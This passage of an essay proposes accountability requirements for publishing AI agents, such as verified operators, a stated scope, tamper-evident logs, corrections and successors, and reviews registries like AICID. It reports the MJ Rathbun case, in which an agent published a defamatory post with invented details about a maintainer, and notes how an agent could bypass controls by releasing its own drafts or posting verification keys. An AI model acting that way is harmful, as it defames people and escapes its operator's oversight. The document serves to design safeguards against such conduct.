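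A named author who read the text would catch only some errors. MJ Rathbun's operator could have seen the insults just by reading the post. They would have had to compare it with what the agent had found about Shambaugh to discover the invented details, just as Lisse would have had to look at Merck's records.

Ghostwriters and their employers also left evidence. Former writers told reporters what instructions they had been given, and a judge released Wyeth's emails, though only after thousands of injured women had sued and lawyers for two publications had asked for the release. An agent cannot come to regret its work and call a journalist years later, so the only evidence of how a post was written may be records that the operator is free to delete.

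## What an author of record for an agent would require in practice

Many doctors signed ghostwritten articles without checking them properly, so an operator's name on an agent's posts would not be enough to show that someone can answer for them. Readers, website hosts and the people an agent writes about would need things they could check for themselves. Eight seem to matter most:

1. An outside body has verified the person or organisation behind the agent.
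2. That person agreed to answer for the agent's texts before it published any.
3. A public statement sets out what the agent may publish.
4. The person, and not only the agent, controls the publishing account.
5. Logs show how the agent came to write each text.
6. Someone reads and answers messages to a published contact address.
7. Someone can correct or withdraw a text, and does so promptly.
8. A successor takes over if the person leaves.

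An operator could fake any of these to some extent, though some fakes are much easier to expose than others.

### Identity, consent and contact

A verified identity gives people someone to hold to account. Shambaugh had nobody, because MJ Rathbun had named itself as its own deployer. But verification can lead to the wrong person. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) warn about the "straw principal", a real person who lends their identity for money or under pressure, or has it stolen. The check then correctly identifies somebody who may have had nothing to do with the agent's work. He, Shan and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, because they say every other real-name registration system has produced one.

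Consent has to come from the person rather than the agent. A dated statement from an account the agent cannot use would be much stronger evidence than a name the agent supplied, as in the TomWikiAssist case. Operators could backdate a statement on their own websites, so an outside registry should hold it.

A contact address is the easiest item to test because anyone can write to it. But a reply proves little, since an operator can have the agent answer complaints about itself, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with comments on GitHub. A better test is whether a justified complaint gets the page changed.

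Operators also lose interest, change jobs and die, while their agents' posts stay online. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents credentials that expire. It also recommends that organisations have a policy stating whether an agent's credentials end, pass to someone else or need fresh approval if the agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. A blogging agent's permission to publish could lapse unless the operator renewed it every three months, so an abandoned agent would stop publishing.

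A successor with the passwords would still need to take over the agent's old posts. An operator could name a friend who never agreed to the role, so the successor should confirm it themselves. A hobbyist with nobody to ask could authorise the host to take posts down.

### Scope and control of the account

A stated scope lets outsiders see when an agent has gone beyond what its operator approved. MJ Rathbun's scope could have been "reports on the agent's own code changes, with no posts about people". An operator could evade this check by writing a scope so broad that no post would break it, or by widening the scope after a complaint. The published scope therefore needs a date and a record of changes.

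Software can enforce part of a scope. Under *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for connecting agents, a central registry would sign an identity card for each agent, containing its identifier, a public key for checking its signatures, and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. A list of permissions can stop an agent from posting to a blog, but it can't easily be used to distinguish a fair post from an unfair one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which reviews about 80 sources, lists five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. One is "semantic intent verification", which roughly means checking that an agent's action matches what someone meant it to do.

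Whoever controls the publishing account can hold a post back or take it down. Before MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would catch impostors who had no access to the accounts. But the agent could have posted the key itself, so the test would not show that a person was in charge.

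An operator can keep control by letting the agent save drafts and using a separate password to release them. If that password is stored on the computer the agent uses, the agent may be able to release drafts itself. The operator can also release a draft without reading it. Software could record how long each draft was open, which would expose somebody who approved 1,000 words in three seconds, but not somebody who left the draft open without reading it.

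### Logs, corrections and withdrawals

Logs help explain a text once people start asking about it. In February, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that the information then online gave "no way of knowing" whether MJ Rathbun was an agent or a human posing as one. GitHub's activity records later partly settled the question. In the Casualty Actuarial Society interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says that someone could have steered the agent for part of its 59-hour run, but not all of it.

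Operators can edit or delete logs they keep themselves. One safeguard is to give an outside service a fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes the log. The log can stay private until there is a dispute. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not that the operator had left out a message from the start.

Most disclosure rules require far less than this. Xexéo finds that they tend to leave unclear whether authors should keep prompts, logs, model versions, intermediate drafts or records of human review.

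A correction should appear on the same page as the original text, where both people and chatbots would see it. MJ Rathbun published its apology as a separate post and left the attack online, so someone who followed a link to the attack could easily miss the apology, and so could software. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask ChatGPT to review his job application, and that it would find the attack and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite.

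If a post has a wrong date or figure, the operator can correct it and add a dated note. The operator should replace an attack on a person with a short notice that explains specifically what was wrong, to avoid the confusion that Ars Technica's retraction caused. The operator should also keep a private copy of the attack, because the person attacked may need it as evidence.

An agent can reasonably fix its own broken links, as MJ Rathbun did, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite a disputed claim without leaving a record of the change, since the new version could hide what the agent originally published.

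Deleting a page may not remove its text from the internet. If a site is built from a public GitHub repository, as many programmers' blogs are, the repository's version history normally keeps deleted pages where anyone can find them. Other websites may also have copied the text. An operator can promise to withdraw a post from their own site and ask others to remove their copies, but can't promise that every copy will be erased.

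### AICID, an identifier for AI scientists

On July 1, 2026, Clément Vidal and Martin Monperrus, two of the researchers who created Rachel So, published *AICID*, a proposal to give each AI author a permanent identifier. It is modeled on ORCID, the standard 16-digit identifier that distinguishes researchers who have the same name. Shared names are a common problem, and *New Author System in the ACL Anthology* (2026), an announcement from a library of papers on language technology, counts 25 different people called Yang Liu. ORCID had issued more than 25 million identifiers by 2025, but its terms restrict them to humans.

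Vidal and Monperrus set five requirements:

1. **A human operator.** Every AICID links to at least one human's ORCID, and that person must log in with it to register the AI author.
2. **Uniqueness and persistence.** Each AICID identifies one AI author, and the operator decides whether it is still the same author after an update.
3. **Structured information.** The record states the model and version, the operator and the date of creation.
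4. **Machine-readable disclosure.** Publishers can include the AICID in a paper's catalogue data, so that databases can mark the paper as AI-authored.
5. **A public registry.** Anyone can look up the record.

An early version of the registry is already online and gives each AI author an identifier and a public profile page. Vidal and Monperrus want a nonprofit to run it, charge universities and publishers for membership, and settle disputes over misuse.

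The most useful part of the registry is the link to a human operator. If somebody found invented data in a paper, the journal could use the registry to find the operator, even if the agent had stopped responding. A journal that bans AI authors could use the same identifier to reject their papers automatically, so publishers could benefit without approving of AI authorship.

The link is only as reliable as the ORCID record behind it. People can register by confirming an email address, which an agent with an email account could probably do too. Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge that AI identities have already obtained identifiers on systems meant for humans. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), an ORCID record combines details the researcher entered with details from verified organisations. A record in which a university has confirmed the person's job is therefore much better evidence than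 a new one containing only a name.

Many operators won't have an ORCID. LaLIST's *Understanding ORCID adoption among academic researchers* (2025) cites earlier findings that between 3% and 42% of researchers had one, and a hobbyist who runs a bug-fixing agent has even less reason to sign up. Another weakness is that operators decide when an agent becomes a new author, so they could register a new identity after a scandal. The registry could reduce this problem by showing every agent linked to the same person.

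An AICID shows readers whom to ask about a paper, but not whether that person read the paper or could withdraw it. The proposed record has no field for human review, a stated scope, a successor or the location of any logs. Some of this would fit better in each paper's record, since an operator might read one paper carefully and publish the next without reading it.

### Other schemes and their adoption

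OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate a worm on a computer, is setting up a registry with stricter conditions. Each agent must have a named human sponsor who is an experienced contributor and can override or withdraw the agent. Agents may not give code final approval, create other agents or email people directly. These rules cover much more of what an author of record needs than an identifier does, but they don't mention posts on an agent's own website. The registry also depends partly on an agent, Mind-of-a-Worm, which checks applications and is due to be its first registered member.

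China is building identity systems for agents in general. Ann Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that national standards released in June 2026 include a unified identity framework for them. A paper by He and colleagues describes a national service that was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that built or run the service. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the operator is, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Websites that deal with the agent never receive the operator's name, and a legal authority has to compel both bodies in order to connect the agent to it.

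This arrangement could identify a defendant, but it wouldn't have given Shambaugh anyone to write to on the first day. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a victim can reach the operator only through a legal process. They defend this requirement because it keeps operators' names from companies. A forwarding address that hid the operator's name would solve much of this problem.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that uses biometric checks, such as a fingerprint or face scan, to tie an operator to an agent's code and configuration. The prototype also produces cryptographic proof of how the program ran. Such a system would make it harder for an operator to deny running the agent or to swap its code unnoticed, but it wouldn't show that the operator had read what the agent wrote.

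Content provenance schemes record where a text or picture came from. HBKU's *What is AIDOI?* describes an identifier for AI-generated objects that also records their owner and a responsible party. PROV, a general format from the web standards body W3C, describes items, the activities that produced them and whoever carried out those activities. Xexéo points out that PROV has no standard category for human review. An operator could still use it to record that they read a draft at 9:40, but they could also make that entry up.

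Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, give some idea of how few agents had such features at the end of 2025. They examined public documents on 30 widely used agents:

| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of its actions | 10 |
| Published details that let websites verify it | 7 |
| Watermarks on generated media | 3 |
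| Cryptographic signature on its web requests | 1 |

For 21 of the agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Some companies may have features they don't document, and these figures are nearly a year old. Still, an operator who wanted to keep proper records of an agent's work would have had a limited choice of products.

Companies that run agents often can't tell them apart either. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When agents share a key, the log records its use but not which agent used it. The researchers assessed ten standards and guidelines and judged only one, for identifying running programs, ready for use.

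Better identity standards would not stop a fully verified agent from publishing nonsense. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes a credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from evidence of how reliable an agent is.

### How much reading an operator would have to do

Suppose an agent publishes 20 posts a day of 1,000 words each, and 2% of them are seriously wrong, or 0.4 a day on average. At 240 words a minute, its operator would need about 83 minutes a day to read them all. If the operator reads a random 10% before release and catches every error in them, about 0.36 bad posts a day still go out, or roughly one every three days. To reduce that to one a month, the operator would have to read about 92% of the posts.

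Reading posts at random is more useful for estimating how often the agent is wrong, but even that takes time. The operator reads 60 posts a month. If 2% of the agent's posts contain a serious error, there is about a 30% chance that none of those 60 does. A month without finding a serious error is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

The operator could instead read every post that names a living person. Suppose three of the 20 daily posts do so, that they contain half of the serious errors, and that a program flags nine out of ten of them. These numbers are also invented, but they allow a comparison:

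| What the operator reads | Minutes a day | Bad posts released per day | Of these, posts naming a living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A random 10% | 8 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Flagged posts | 11 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Everything | 83 | 0 | 0 |

Three more minutes of work a day reduces bad posts about living people from one every five or six days to one every 50 days. If posts about people contained only a tenth of the serious errors, reading the flagged posts would stop slightly fewer errors in total than reading posts at random, but it would still stop most of the errors that could damage someone's reputation.

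A program can find names fairly easily, but it might miss a post about "the maintainer who closed my request". Operators would also need to flag other risky subjects, such as medical advice or accusations against a company. Wikipedia's bot policy similarly distinguishes predictable edits from those that depend on context.

All these figures optimistically assume that the reader notices every error. Checking the facts as well, as the European Commission expects of a reviewer, would add 200 minutes a day at ten minutes a post, for a total of nearly five hours. An operator without that much time can have the agent publish less.

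### The MJ Rathbun case with these requirements in place

The identity requirement would have applied first, before the agent sent matplotlib any code. An operator who took care to stay anonymous might have given up the experiment rather than register the agent under their real name. If they had registered, their advance consent would not have stopped the attack, because they had already told the agent to blog without waiting for approval.

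The best chance to prevent the attack came in the 30 to 40 minutes after Shambaugh closed the agent's request. If the agent's scope had excluded posts about people, and its account had let it save only drafts, the attack would have remained a draft unless the operator published it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog, who was promoting his own approval software, made much the same point.

The operator might have released the post anyway. They later told the agent to be more professional, which suggests they would have disliked the tone, but they also left the attack online. The scope would also have had to cover comments on other sites. Otherwise the agent could still have accused Shambaugh of prejudice on the matplotlib page, where it posted the link to its attack.

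A working contact would have made the most difference once the attack was public. Shambaugh could have written to the operator that day, instead of publishing an appeal and waiting several days. An operator who had promised to withdraw harmful posts could have replaced the attack with a notice by the time the agent apologised, later on February 11. Some people would already have read the attack, but many of those who followed links to it during the next week would not have seen it.

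The logs would have mattered about a week later, when people argued over whether the operator had ordered the attack and could have used them to check who changed the personality file and when. A successor would have mattered later, after the account went inactive, when somebody still needed to be able to add a correction or take the post down.

### Costs and evasion

Some people with good reasons to publish anonymously may use agents. An employee might run an agent that summarises safety complaints about their own industry, and a public link to an ORCID would expose the employee. A registry could hold the name privately, much as a BMJ editor does for an "anonymous" author, and forward messages. But whoever holds the name can leak it, or a court can order its release. He and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies in their system, so the system offers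 little protection to critics of the government.

The work would also be harder for a hobbyist, who has to read posts and answer complaints in their spare time, than for a company that can assign staff to it. Requirements could depend on what an agent publishes. A weather bot might need only a contact address and a way to stop it, while an agent that writes about people would need everything on the list.

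Operators who identify their agents honestly may already be at a disadvantage. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular websites in October with a program that sometimes identified itself as an AI agent and sometimes as an ordinary browser. When it called itself ChatGPT-User, about 21% of the sites refused a page that they served when it claimed to be a browser. On a smaller group of sites, 61% of the refusals to agents disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome.

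Large companies can avoid much of this because websites recognise their network addresses. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real service to fetch 180 pages that had refused their own program when it used the name of Anthropic's Claude-User, and the service received 77% of them. Small operators have no such addresses, so Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests that would let anyone prove which agent is calling. They measured whether agents could read pages, not publish them, but a registry for publishing agents could create the same incentive to pose as a human if registration brought only restrictions.

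Some operators will ignore any voluntary scheme. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that some browsing agents don't identify themselves, so systems that rely on self-identification don't work. A host could require a verified sponsor before an agent opens an account, but an operator who wants to attack someone can pose as a human or run their own server.

The ACL Anthology offers a milder alternative to exclusion. It gives authors with an ORCID a "verified" page and marks the others as unverified. If blogs and social networks did the same, readers would have some warning before they believed an attack from an account with nobody behind it. But the same warning would appear beside human writers who had good reasons to stay anonymous.
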